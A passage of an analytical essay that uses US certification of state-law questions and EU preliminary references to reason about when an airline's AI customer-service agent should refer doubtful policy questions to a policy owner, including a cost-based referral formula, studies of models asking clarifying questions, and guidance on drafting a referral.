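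Koehn Breland cites *McKesson* as evidence that the Supreme Court strongly urges certification. The result supports this, but the reasoning is more restrained. Read with *Arizonans*, it suggests that a court may certify a question simply because it is novel and unsettled, but is at fault only if it declines to certify when something more is at stake.

The second reason in *McKesson* has a close counterpart in the airline example. Suppose the passenger argues that the ban on flight changes doesn't cover upgraded tickets and that, if it does, it breaks consumer law. The legal question is harder, and an answer from the airline's lawyers could affect every basic economy ticket. If the policy owner rules that the ban doesn't cover upgraded tickets, nobody has to answer the legal question for this passenger. An agent should ask what the policy means first when the answer could make it unnecessary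 to settle a larger question.

The Supreme Court also said in *City of Houston v. Hill* (1987) that a federal court should not certify a question about an unambiguous state law in the hope that the state court will rewrite it. Likewise, an agent that finds the ban clear but harsh has no question to refer. It can suggest a policy change through whatever channel the airline has for suggestions.

### What the appeals courts weigh

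The federal appeals courts, most of which cover a group of states called a circuit, have added their own factors. Koehn Breland collects them from ten courts. The table groups them by subject and adds a version for agents.

| Factor | Circuits that mention it | Version for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain state law is | Second, Fifth to Eleventh, D.C. | How close are the competing readings? |
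| Whether the answer depends on a policy choice | First, Second, Eighth, Ninth, Tenth | Does it depend on what the organization wants? |
| Importance to the state or the public | First, Second, Sixth, Seventh, Ninth, D.C. | How much money or harm is involved? |
| Effect on later cases | First, Seventh, Ninth | Will the question come up again? |
| Whether the answer would settle the case | Second, Seventh, Tenth | What would remain to be decided? |
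| Delay, expense and other practical limits | Second, Fifth, Tenth, Eleventh | Can this customer wait? |
| The state court's caseload | Ninth | How long is the policy owner's queue? |

Almost all the courts consider uncertainty when deciding whether to ask, but they describe it differently. The Eleventh Circuit looks for "substantial doubt". The Tenth asks whether a question is so novel that the judges feel uncomfortable deciding it without guidance, so the result depends partly on their temperament. The Sixth sees less need to certify if well-established principles can govern the answer, even if the state court has never addressed the exact question. The Sixth Circuit's test is the easiest for an agent to use, because the agent can look for a principle in the rulings instead of examining how sure it feels.

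The Seventh Circuit also considers a case a poor candidate for certification if the question depends heavily on particular facts, if there isn't much uncertainty or if the answer won't dispose of the case.

Several courts also weigh comity, the respect one court system owes another. An agent owes its policy owner something closer to obedience, so comity does little to help the agent decide whether the choice belongs to the organization.

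None of these lists assigns weights. On the upgrade question, most factors favor asking: the readings are almost equally plausible, the choice depends on what the airline wants, and other passengers will try the same thing. A customer's need for an answer in the next ten minutes is a reason not to ask. Two conscientious judges, or two copies of an agent, could use the same list and disagree about which factor should carry the most weight.

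### How judges who certified rated it

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, sent a questionnaire to 64 judges who had taken part in cases where a state court answered a certified question. Of the 49 who replied, 41 called the state court's answer extremely useful, 37 had a very positive opinion of the procedure, and 21 said the answer had resolved the case (Seron, 1983, *Certifying Questions of State Law*).

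The same 49 judges also rated how much weight they gave various factors in deciding to certify, though some left items blank.

| Factor | Judges who gave it great weight |
|---|---|
| The question involved a new state statute or one that no court had yet interpreted | 29 |
| The closeness of the question of state law | 27 |
| The strength of the state's interest in that area of law | 23 |
| Avoiding inconsistency with later state decisions | 18 |
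| Past experience of how useful the state court's answers were | 17 |
| Delay while waiting for the answer | 1 |
| The parties wanted certification | 0 |

The judges gave delay little weight, even though 25 of them thought certification had slowed their cases. They gave the parties' wishes even less weight, and in most instances the court itself had raised the possibility of certification. An agent has good reason to treat a passenger's wishes the same way. A demand that the agent "check with someone" doesn't make the policy's meaning less clear, though the passenger may have pointed out a reading that does.

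One judge interpreted a state provision that no court had construed, and then discovered that trial judges were allowed to certify questions. The judge withdrew the decision and sent the question to the state's highest court, which gave the opposite answer. Without certification, lawyers would have had only the wrong decision, written by a judge who had never practised or sat in that state.

The survey has a serious bias. According to Seron's description of the method, it covered only judges who had sat on cases in which the state court had replied. It therefore left out judges who dislike certification and never use it, as well as those who waited months for a refusal. The survey shows that judges who asked and got an answer were glad they had asked, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about how often judges should ask.

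### A $2.3 million difference between two courts

When Thomas Lindenberg died in 2013, his former wife, Tamarin, was the beneficiary of his $350,000 life insurance policy. The insurer, Jackson National, refused to pay until she obtained waivers from other possible claimants and had a court appoint guardians for the couple's two children. She sued in federal court. The jury awarded her the $350,000, another $87,500 for the insurer's bad faith, and $3 million in punitive damages. A Tennessee statute capped punitive damages in her case at $700,000. She argued that the cap violated the state constitution's right to a jury trial.

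The trial judge did ask Tennessee's highest court, in December 2015, whether the cap on punitive damages was constitutional. More than six months later, the court declined to answer in *Tamarin Lindenberg, et al. v. Jackson National Life Insurance Company* (2016). The law firm Baker Donelson explains in *US Court of Appeals Declares Tennessee Punitive Damages Cap Unconstitutional* that the trial judge had left out a preliminary question, whether Lindenberg could receive punitive damages at all on top of the statutory penalty for bad faith. The trial judge then upheld the cap and reduced the award.

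Both sides appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which could have certified the two questions together. According to Koehn Breland, the Tennessee court had suggested trying certification again at that stage. But in *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance Co* (2018), the Sixth Circuit answered both questions itself, holding that punitive damages were available and predicting that the Tennessee Supreme Court would find the cap unconstitutional.

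The majority based its prediction on old cases. It found that juries in North Carolina, from whose territory Tennessee was formed, were awarding punitive damages when Tennessee adopted its constitution in 1796. Tennessee decisions from 1839 and 1940 had treated the amount as a question for the jury. There was also evidence against the prediction. North Carolina's highest court had upheld that state's own cap, though the majority thought differences between the two constitutions explained this. Tennessee courts also strongly presume that a statute is constitutional. One of the three judges dissented in part.

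The Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2019. Judge Eric Clay, who had written the majority opinion, defended trusting judges' experience and discretion and objected to "rigid, mechanical, and unflinching criteria" for certification. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had filed a brief against the ruling, reports in *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance* (2019) that four other judges encouraged courts to certify the question in future instead of applying the decision.

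By then a plaintiff in another case was trying to extend the prediction. A jury had awarded Jodi McClay $930,000 for noneconomic harm, such as pain and suffering, after she was injured in an airport shop. Tennessee caps such damages separately, and she argued that the reasoning in *Lindenberg* invalidated that cap too. Baker Donelson's *Tennessee Supreme Court Accepts Certification of Non-Economic Damages Cap Question* reports that the trial judge asked the state court instead of extrapolating from *Lindenberg*. The state court upheld the cap, according to the Tennessee Courts' *Tennessee Supreme Court Holds Statutory Cap On Noneconomic Damages Does Not Violate*. In the same 2020 opinion, it called the Sixth Circuit's *Lindenberg* decision unpersuasive.

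The Tennessee Supreme Court still had not ruled on the punitive cap itself when Koehn Breland wrote, nearly five years after *Lindenberg*. State courts therefore went on applying the cap, while federal courts in Tennessee could not. The same $3 million verdict was worth the full amount in federal court but only $700,000 in state court, which gives plaintiffs a strong reason to choose federal court.

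An airline could produce the same result by accident. If its chat agent lets passengers upgrade and then change flights, but its phone staff refuse, passengers will soon tell one another to use the chat.

The trial judge in *Lindenberg* did ask for a ruling but didn't get one. The case still shows how a guess can outlast the dispute it was made for. It also concerned the validity of a statute, where discretion over whether to ask is hardest to defend. A rule like *Foto-Frost* would have required a referral, but the American system let two judges refuse to enforce a state's law based on a prediction. This is another reason to keep questions of validity out of an agent's discretion.

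### The case against asking often

The earliest objections to certification came from Supreme Court justices. In *Clay v. Sun Insurance Office* (1960), the Court praised a 1945 Florida statute that allowed certification but had never been used. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that state courts would be "deciding cases piecemeal", without a full record, and called the delay exasperating. Justice William Douglas complained of making people travel "a long, expensive road to obtain justice".

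The case proved them right. A man had lost property in Florida in 1955 and sued his insurer in 1957. Florida's highest court answered the certified question in his favor in 1961, but the dispute did not end until the Supreme Court ruled again in 1964. Much of that delay, though, came from the constitutional argument rather than from certification.

Seron's figures give a better sense of the usual delay. The median case took 38.5 months from filing to end, including a little over six months waiting for the state court's answer. At least one case waited 30 months. Seron argues that even six months overstates the added delay, because the federal court would have needed time to research the question itself. That argument is fair for judges, but it doesn't hold for an agent, which can research a fare rule in seconds. Almost all of the policy owner's response time is therefore extra waiting for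 the passenger.

Judge John R. Brown, whom Seron cites, gave another reply that applies better to AI agents. He observed that the time lost in one case is more than recovered in later cases that raise the same or a related question. Elias (2020) makes a similar point about class actions, where one lawsuit decides the claims of many people, such as buyers of laptops that a manufacturer knew would fail or coffee-shop workers who went unpaid for a few minutes after each shift. Elias wants state high courts to decide such questions because one answer governs so many claims. An airline agent's decision resembles a class action more than an ordinary lawsuit, since its reading of the ban affects every passenger who tries the upgrade.

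Critics also worry that judges will certify questions to avoid hard work. The Supreme Court's warning that difficulty is no excuse addresses this in principle, but it is hard to tell whether a judge found a question uncertain or merely tedious. Agents don't get bored, but training that punishes every breach of policy can also lead them to ask unnecessarily. The Sixth Circuit's factor is a useful check because a supervisor can ask which established principle the agent considered and why that principle didn't settle the question.

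A judge in Seron's survey raised a more serious objection, writing that if southern states had offered certification between 1956 and 1965, it might have delayed decisions on constitutional rights in the civil rights cases. Sending a question to the body whose conduct is in dispute can postpone a remedy, and that body may be in no hurry. For example, an airline keeps a passenger's money while its policy owner considers a refund. When delay benefits the organization and hurts the customer, the agent should count it as a reason to decide the case itself or hand it to someone who can decide quickly.

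### Which agents can have discretion

Under the European model, a court of last instance has a duty to ask and must justify not asking. The American model leaves the judge free to decide and lists reasons that might favor asking. Neither produces certainty. A duty with exceptions can send too many questions to the body that answers them, or lead courts to stretch the exceptions. Discretion guided by factors leaves little to enforce, and a court that refuses to certify may not say why. *Poe v. Northwestern Mutual Life Insurance Company* (2025), a petition to the Supreme Court, asked whether federal courts should have to explain themselves when a party has requested certification.

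Federal courts in the US can choose whether to certify a question of state law, even though no state court can correct their misreading of that law in the same case. By the test proposed earlier for agents, they therefore decide at last instance. The system tolerates this partly because a federal prediction does not bind the state's courts. Tennessee's judges could ignore *Lindenberg* and keep applying the cap, so the prediction, even if it was wrong, never became Tennessee law.

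For an agent, then, it matters who else applies the policy. Suppose the chat agent handles 3% of the airline's ticket changes, and experienced staff who can consult the policy owner handle the rest. If the agent misreads the policy, the error affects few changes and is noticeable because the staff handle theirs differently. If the agent handles 95%, its misreading becomes the airline's usual practice, and hardly anyone is left to apply the policy correctly. It makes sense to let the first agent choose whether to ask, provided that someone compares its decisions with the staff's, and to give the second a duty to ask.

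Discretion also suits the drafting agent described earlier, because a bad guess wastes some of its reviewer's time but doesn't harm the customer. It also suits a research assistant that summarizes what a policy probably allows, as long as the reader knows the summary is a prediction.

Judge Clay's defence of discretion relied on the experience of the judges who exercise it. Copies of a language model may share whatever experience the model has and still come out differently on the same facts, as the agents in the returns experiment did. An agent with discretion therefore needs more direction than a judge gets. An airline could turn the factors into an instruction like this:

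The agent may decide a doubtful question itself or refer it when a supervisor with authority over the policy will review the decision in time to correct it. It should normally refer the question if the possible readings are about equally plausible, the choice between them depends on what the airline wants, and other customers are likely to raise the same question. It should normally decide if past rulings supply a principle that covers the point, or if waiting would hurt the customer more than a wrong answer that the supervisor can correct. When it decides, it should use rulings and published explanations to predict the policy owner's answer, and tell the supervisor that the answer is a prediction.

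Under this instruction, an agent that drafts replies for a supervisor would refer the upgrade question to the policy owner the first time it came up. If the passenger's original flight left in an hour, the agent would give the supervisor its best prediction immediately, and could still ask the owner the general question for future passengers. A federal court can't usefully predict first and ask later, because once it has given judgment it has no pending case in which to certify the question.

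## Setting the threshold by what errors and rulings cost

American judges don't assign numbers to the factors they weigh. An organization can estimate what wrong decisions and a ruling would each cost, and tell the agent to refer a question when the expected errors would cost more than the ruling. Courts don't calculate this way, and the dollar figures in the airline example below are invented.

### The rule

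The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the agent's reading of the policy differs from the policy owner's
- *L*, the loss from each case the agent decides wrongly
- *n*, the number of similar cases the ruling would govern, including the current one
- *c*, the cost of the owner's time
- *d*, the cost of the delay

An agent that decides alone can expect to lose *p* × *L* in each case, or *n* × *p* × *L* in all. An agent that asks avoids those losses but pays *c* + *d*. It should therefore refer the question when

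*n* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *d*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the airline's agent has misread the ban on flight changes. Each wrong decision costs $200, the owner's time costs $150, and keeping the passenger waiting costs $10. With one passenger, the expected loss is $20 and a ruling costs $160, so the agent shouldn't ask. With eight passengers, the expected loss equals the cost of the ruling. With nine, the expected loss is $180, so the agent should ask.

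Dividing *c* + *d* by *n* × *L* gives the amount of doubt at which asking breaks even:

| Similar cases | Break-even chance of a misreading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 40 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.4% |

If there are only two readings, an agent's doubt about its own can't exceed 50%, because past that point it would switch to the other. So with these figures, no amount of doubt justifies a referral when the question affects one passenger, but any doubt above 2% does when it affects 40. A strict *acte clair* standard therefore makes sense for questions that recur dozens of times and is wasteful for questions that don't. Bobek wanted judges to consider whether a question was likely to arise again, which amounts to asking about *n*.

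An agent can't determine *n* from a single conversation. If 40 copies each treat their passenger as a single case, each will compare an expected loss of $20 with the $160 cost of a ruling and decide alone. The airline's expected loss will then be $800, when one ruling would have cost $160. The airline has to estimate from its transcripts how often the question comes up and give the agent that number.

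Legislators face a similar trade-off. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that precise rules usually cost more to create than vague standards, but that standards tend to cost more each time someone interprets or applies them. A ruling turns a vague clause into something closer to a rule, so it is worthwhile when many people will use the clause.

### What the rule assumes

The formula assumes that the ruling is final, that the agent applies it correctly, and that nobody would otherwise have corrected the errors. Each assumption can fail, but the airline can adjust for most of these failures.

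Some rulings lead to further questions. In a case that a German court referred in 1993, the Court of Justice ruled that garments counted as pyjamas for customs purposes if they were worn mainly in bed, even if not exclusively. Germany's Federal Finance Court then asked whether the same was true of nightdresses, because customs officers had classified some garments from Thailand as dresses and charged a higher duty. In *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Jacobs delivered on 10 July 1997*, Jacobs (1997) used the case to warn that the Court's approach attracted "a virtually infinite number of questions", since any application of a rule can be presented as a question about its meaning. If a ruling on upgrades to economy only prompts another question about upgrades to business class, it governs fewer cases than the airline expected, so the estimate of *n* was too high.

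An agent may also misapply the ruling. In the returns experiment by Borkakoty and colleagues, definite rules improved the agents' scores only modestly. If an agent would still get 3% of cases wrong after a ruling, the ruling prevents only the errors above 3%, so the break-even doubt at 40 cases rises from 2% to 5%.

If someone would eventually catch the mistake, *n* should count only the cases until then. If staff read 2% of transcripts at random, they will open one containing the mistake after about 50 wrong decisions, on average. If the reader recognizes the misreading and can correct it, *n* is closer to 50, even if the question will come up 1,000 times. If a supervisor checks every draft the agent writes, *n* is close to zero.

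The cost of delay can also grow. If ten more passengers ask the same question before the ruling arrives and all of them wait, *d* is $110.

The formula doesn't apply to doubts about whether a policy is valid. Under the *Foto-Frost* approach, the agent has no power to disregard the policy, however little harm a mistake would do.

### When the agent is too sure

Suppose the agent expects the upgrade question to come up 20 times and puts the chance of a misreading at 2%. Its expected loss from deciding alone is $80, less than the $160 cost of a ruling, so it doesn't ask. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $400, which is $240 more than the ruling would cost the airline. With the correct estimate, the agent would ask if it expected at least nine cases, but at 2% it decides alone for up to 40, where the expected loss is $640 more than the cost of asking.

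Overestimating the chance of a wrong guess costs less than underestimating it. An agent that puts the chance at 10% when it is really 2% spends $160 on a ruling to avoid $80 of expected losses over 20 cases, so it wastes $80. A needless referral can waste at most the price of the ruling, while a wrong guess repeated 20 times can cost $4,000.

The airline can estimate *p* for a new question from how often its agent has disagreed with the owner's past rulings. If the agent was wrong in 10% of the cases where it claimed 2% doubt, the airline can use 10% in the calculation instead. But owners mostly answer questions that somebody found doubtful, so their rulings are little help in estimating how often an agent errs when it sees no doubt. Where the plausible range for *p* includes the break-even point, the difference in cost between the two mistakes favors asking, at least for questions that recur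 and while the owner has time.

### Agents that calculate whether to ask

The formula is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to be after an answer than before it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The paper also cites research on how much people lose recovering from a badly timed interruption. An organization should include that loss in *c*.

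*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a language model do this calculation before questioning a user. The model estimates how likely each possible intention is and finds the best action given those estimates. It then works out the best action after each answer the user might give to a question. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

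In one test, the agent had to guess an animal, for 1 point, or diagnose a disease from real conversations between doctors and patients, for 10 points. Each question deducted the same number of points in both tasks, and the agent kept asking for longer when diagnosing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 points per question, the method scored 5.01, against 3.65 for the best of the simpler strategies that the researchers tuned for comparison. With a penalty of 0.20 points, it scored −0.96, worse than the zero an agent would have scored by never asking.

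Some of those simpler strategies told the agent to ask until its confidence passed a fixed level. The best level was 90% when the penalty for asking was 0.01, and 50% when it was 0.10. An instruction such as "ask unless you are 90% sure" can therefore be right for one penalty and wrong for another. The calculation can also go wrong, because the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes were more serious.

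### Training a model to heed a price

An organization could instead state in the agent's instructions how burdensome a question is and rely on the agent to take that into account. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* that models may need training to do this.

Their assistant receives questions that can have several meanings. For example, a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, without specifying the men's or women's team. The assistant can guess, answer for both teams or ask which one the user means. Its instructions specify a penalty for each clarifying question and another for each word of the final answer. Its reward is the accuracy of the final answer, from 0 to 100, minus those penalties. If asking would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the assistant should ask when the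 penalty for a question is 2 points but not when it is 20.

For training, one copy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, played the user and another played the assistant. They held many conversations about each question, with different penalties. The researchers found the sequence of actions with the highest average score across all the question's possible meanings, so that a lucky guess wouldn't count as a good strategy. They then trained the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence, and repeated the process twice with the improved model.

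| Model | Asks when a question is free | Asks at a cost of 2 | Asks at a cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Without the training, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash moved in the right direction, but it too often gave answers covering several meanings. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties it had not seen in training. However, on individual questions where raising the penalty from 0 to 20 changed whether it was best to ask, it made the correct change in only 45% of cases.

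Newer models may handle prices better, and an airline can test this by changing the stated price and counting the referrals. A simpler option is to have the agent estimate *p* and let ordinary software supply the other four numbers and do the multiplication. A change in the owner's workload then takes effect immediately, however well the model handles prices.

### When the interpreter has too many questions

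So far, *c* has been a fixed $150. Asking a busy policy owner costs more than that, because each question delays others. The Court of Justice's experience shows how persistent such a queue can be, although applying that experience to agents is an inference.

Gaudissart, in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, reports that the Court registered 580 references in 2025, the most in five years. It closed 561 and had 772 pending at year's end, about sixteen and a half months of work at that pace. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) gives an average of 16.9 months for a preliminary ruling, down from 17.2 in 2024.

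Those 580 exclude another 65 references that went to the General Court, the EU court below the Court of Justice. According to the European Parliament's *Statute of the Court of Justice*, pending references had been increasing and taking longer because so many were being made and more of them were complex or sensitive. Since October 2024 the General Court has therefore handled references in six fields: VAT, excise duties, the customs code, tariff classification, emissions trading, and passenger compensation for denied boarding, delays and cancellations. The 2025 transfers included 24 references on VAT and 18 on passenger compensation, the field of the earlier questions about birds and volcanoes.

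The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The rules on the transfer from the Court of Justice* (2024) explains that national courts still send every request to the Court of Justice, which sorts them between itself and the General Court. Mondaq's *Partial transfer of preliminary reference procedures to the General Court* adds that the Court of Justice keeps requests that raise separate questions about the treaties, general principles or fundamental rights. The Court of Justice can also review a General Court ruling that seriously threatens the unity or consistency of EU law.

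An airline could copy this arrangement by letting a deputy rule on routine fare questions while the policy owner keeps the questions of principle. Agents should still send every question to one place, so that they don't have to work out who should rule on it. This may reduce the policy owner's load only modestly, since the transfer took about a tenth of the references made in 2025 and the Court's own intake was still at a five-year high.

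The Court's statistics also show how one problem can fill a queue. Italian courts sent 110 of the 580 references, half of them in February alone. Gaudissart attributes the high total largely to questions about one asylum directive, particularly about what makes a country a "safe country of origin". Copies of an agent could easily fill the policy owner's queue in the same way. If 20 of them refer the upgrade question on one morning, the owner needs only one of the referrals. An agent should first check a shared list of pending questions and, if its question is already there, add its passenger to the count.

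### Pricing the owner's attention

Suppose eight questions a week pass the airline's test, but the policy owner has time for only five. Rulings on them would prevent expected losses of $2,000, $1,200, $900, $600, $400, $300, $240 and $180. If the questions take about the same time to answer, the owner should answer the five with the largest expected losses. The airline can select those five by raising *c* from $150 to $340, so that agents refer a question only if a ruling would prevent more than $350 in expected losses. With a 10% doubt and a loss of $200 per case, the upgrade question would then have to come up 18 times, instead of nine, before an agent referred it.

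This works for a stable flow of similar questions, but the best order can be harder to find when several agents are waiting for one person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents whose tasks are each missing a fact, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period an agent can search old records for the missing fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait, and it can send the human a question at any point. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If an agent finds the fact while its question is pending, it withdraws the question. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

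An agent's uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether it should ask, even when no other agents need the human's time. In one example, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the fact, and the human is free half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search the records first. An equally uncertain agent with a unit of other work left should ask immediately, because it can work while it waits. Asking immediately raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues conclude that organizations shouldn't judge agents by how rarely they ask.

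When several agents have questions, the right order for answering them also depends on which other questions are waiting. Suppose question A is urgent, but its agent can probably find the answer in the records. Question B is less urgent, but its agent probably can't find the answer there. If these are the only two questions, the human should answer A first. But if there is also a question C that only the human can answer, the human should start with B. A's agent can search the records in the meantime and will probably find the answer, leaving the human free to answer C. So no method that scores each question separately can always put the right one first.

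Their solution, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, starts from problems small enough to solve exactly. It calculates how much each task would lose if it had its own human, and how much each pair would lose if the two shared one. The difference is the added loss from sharing. For example, if the human is available half the time and two stalled tasks lose 4 and 1 per period of delay, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the added loss is 2. The policy sums these added losses across all pairs to estimate future losses, chooses the plan with the lowest loss for the current period, and repeats the calculation in the next.

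Wang and colleagues prove that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack the fact they need. When only the human can supply the missing facts, the policy's cost is at most twice the minimum. They have no such general guarantee for cases where searches may still succeed.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the minimum and never exceeded it by more than 1.87%. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of crude rules such as always asking. Most of that reduction came from weighing costs at all, since a version that ignored the other agents averaged only 1.24% above the minimum. Taking the other agents into account reduced cost by 2.3% with four tasks and by 12.1% with 48.

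The researchers also had the model gpt-6.1-sol carry out purchasing tasks, with a script playing the human. When searching was expensive and the human was available a quarter of the time, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than the version that ignored other agents, but there were only ten sets of tasks and the saving varied widely among them. When searching was still expensive but the human was always available, the policy saved nothing.

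The ordering problem is often easier for referrals than in the general model. Once an agent has searched the past rulings without success, only the policy owner can answer its question. Wang and colleagues show that if the waiting agents also have no other work, the owner should first answer the question with the highest cost of delay. The reversal between A and B can't happen here, because it depended on a search that might succeed.

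The agents in the model never act on a guess, so it can't show when an agent should decide alone. Each answer in the model also helps only one task, whereas a ruling on upgrades might help 40 passengers. The airline should therefore add up the delays of everyone waiting for the same ruling before it decides which question the owner sees first.

### Losses that are hard to price

Setting *L* at $200 requires deciding whose losses count. The airline loses money if the agent wrongly allows a flight change, but if the agent wrongly refuses one, the passenger loses and the airline may even gain by selling a new ticket. The airline should count the passenger's losses as well as its own, because otherwise it would have its agent ask for a ruling before allowing a doubtful change but never before refusing one.

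Some losses have no sensible price, such as a missed funeral or a false accusation of fraud. The airline can instead calculate how large a loss would have to be to justify asking. For a single case with a 10% doubt, the threshold is $1,600. A manager who can't put a figure on a missed funeral may still be sure that it is worse than losing $1,600. For a few kinds of harm, it is more honest to skip the arithmetic and require the agent to ask whenever it finds a real doubt.

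The expected loss also doesn't show the worst outcome. With 40 cases and 10% doubt, the expected loss is $800, but if every copy of the agent reads the ban the same way, the airline loses either nothing or $8,000. An organization that couldn't afford the larger loss should ask at a lower level of doubt.

The agent should use these figures only to decide whether to ask, not what the policy permits. Suppose it is 90% sure that the ban covers upgraded tickets, wrongly allowing a change costs $200, and wrongly refusing one would cost this passenger $2,500. The expected loss is $180 from allowing the change and $250 from refusing it. An agent that minimized expected losses would allow a change it believes the airline forbids.

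### The value of uniformity

The airline should add a separate term to the formula for the cost of inconsistency, which arises even when no individual decision is wrong. Suppose the airline doesn't mind which reading of the ban its agents adopt. *L* is then zero, so without the added term no agent should ever ask. But copies that read the ban differently will treat identical passengers differently, and passengers who hear about it will keep trying until a copy says yes. If this costs the airline $5 per case in complaints and repeated attempts, 40 cases cost $200, which is enough to pay for a ruling that merely picks one reading.

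Lawyers disagree about how much uniformity is worth pursuing. Bobek argues that the duty to refer should secure uniform rules, and that courts applying the same rule may reach different results in particular cases. Bobic (2025) goes further. She thinks the Court of Justice should pursue the coherence of EU law instead of its uniformity, and accept that courts of last instance needn't refer every case that involves EU law. This requires a high level of trust in those courts.

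An airline has less reason to trust copies of a model whose readings it hasn't checked. It can also get consistency far more easily than the EU can, by giving every copy the same one-sentence instruction. When only consistency matters, the policy owner could authorize a supervisor to choose that instruction, and spend their own time on questions where the airline cares which answer is chosen.

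## Putting the question, acting while it is pending and using the answer

An agent that has decided to refer must write a question that a busy policy owner can answer, handle the case while it waits, and then apply the answer in a way that later agents can follow. Courts have detailed rules for each step. Applying those rules to AI agents is an inference, but two studies of language models bear directly on the last step.

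### What the answering court needs to know

National judges can follow the *Empfehlungen an die nationalen Gerichte bezüglich der Vorlage von Vorabentscheidungsersuchen* (2024), the German text of the current recommendations on preliminary references from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A request must contain the relevant facts, or at least the facts the question assumes, and the national rules that may apply. It must also explain why the judge doubts the meaning or validity of the EU provision and how that provision relates to the national rules. If any of this is missing, the Court may refuse to answer.

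The recommendations suggest that about ten pages are often enough for a request. The Court has to translate the request into every official language, but it doesn't translate annexes, so anything essential belongs in the request itself. Readers must also be able to understand the questions "on their own terms", without the reasons that accompany them (Düsterhaus, 2025, *Preliminary ruling references*). *Vade mecum* (Szpunar, 2025) includes a model request for judges with the same elements.

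American certification orders contain less. According to Koehn Breland, an order should set out the question of law and the facts that give it context. But some states require more. Idaho's highest court may decline a question that the order doesn't define clearly, and Pennsylvania's accepts a question only if nobody disputes the material facts.

An agent should send its policy owner the facts, the exact text, the competing readings and what it would do under each. It should quote the text even if the owner wrote it, because the agent may be working from an old version. The CJEU similarly asks judges to give the exact title and date of each act and to replace names with initials. An agent has a further reason to leave out personal details, since a sad story may lead the owner to make an exception for one passenger instead of interpreting the rule.

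The judge may also propose an answer to the Court. Petrić (2024) notes that some national courts do this, and the CJEU considers it particularly useful in urgent cases. An agent's proposal could also save time, because the owner might only have to confirm it. But a busy owner may confirm whatever the agent prefers, and the agent's misreading would then become a ruling that every copy follows. The agent should therefore put its own view last, after the best argument for each reading. The airline can also withhold the agent's view from some referrals to see whether the owner's answers change.

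### How general the question should be

In *Christensen v. Southern Normal School* (2001), which Koehn Breland describes, a federal court gave Alabama's highest court a choice of two questions. Alabama doesn't allow lawsuits for educational malpractice, and the federal court asked for either a standard for recognizing plaintiffs who were trying to get around that rule or a decision on whether these plaintiffs were doing so. The Alabama court supplied the standard and left the federal court to apply it. An agent should also ask for a standard, because a decision about one passenger gives it little help with the next.

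A question can also be too general. In *Magliarditi v. TransFirst Group* (2019), a federal court sent Nevada's highest court seven questions about when a creditor can treat a debtor and a separate legal entity as one. The Nevada court answered five but declined the two about trusts, because the record didn't show what kind of trusts were involved. A question to a policy owner should likewise include any fact that could plausibly change the rule. For the upgrade question, those facts include whether the passenger pays for the upgrade and whether the passenger wants it only to change flights.

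The answering court can usually change the question. The model statute on certification lets a state court reformulate the question, though its drafters wanted to discourage changes so large that the court would be giving advice on a dispute that didn't exist. The Court of Justice also reformulates questions, and it can ask the national court for clarification. A policy owner should be able to do both, since the owner may see a related problem that the agent has missed.

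An owner who reformulates the question can leave the original one unanswered. Suppose the owner replies that upgraded passengers "receive economy conditions from the time of the upgrade". This seems to allow the flight change, but the owner may have been thinking only of seats and baggage. The agent should work out what it would do under the answer and, if that is still unclear, ask again before acting.

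### The airline question, badly and well

A hurried agent might write this:

> A basic economy passenger is very upset that they can't change flights and is willing to pay for an upgrade. Is it OK to go ahead? This is urgent.

The owner can't tell whether the agent wants an interpretation or an exception. The message also omits the clause that causes the difficulty and gives no deadline. Asking "How do basic economy restrictions work after an upgrade?" would be no better, because the owner would have to consider baggage, seats, refunds and cancellations to settle one point about flight changes.

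A better referral puts the question first:

> Does the ban on changing basic economy flights still apply after a passenger has paid to upgrade to economy? The current policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets economy passengers change flights. It also lets all passengers change cabin "without changing the flights". A passenger with a basic economy ticket wants to travel two days later and will pay for the upgrade and any difference in fare. The later flight has seats. The passenger has not upgraded yet and wants to do so only to change flights. If the ban depends on the original ticket, the agent will refuse. This reading fits the condition on cabin changes and stops passengers from avoiding the ban. If the ban depends on the current cabin, the agent will sell the upgrade and move the passenger, who will then hold an economy ticket and have paid the economy price. No ruling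 covers this point. Agents have allowed the change 40 times and refused it 25 times. This agent leans towards refusing. It is holding a seat on the later flight until 6 p.m. tomorrow, and the original flight leaves in five days.

The owner can answer this in one sentence, and the answer will cover every passenger who tries the same thing. If the owner wants a different rule for passengers who upgraded weeks earlier for the legroom, the owner can use the facts to distinguish the two groups.

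### What a court can do while it waits

A reference normally pauses the national case until the answer arrives. The national court can still order interim measures to protect someone's position in the meantime. The conditions for ordering them depend on which rule is in doubt.

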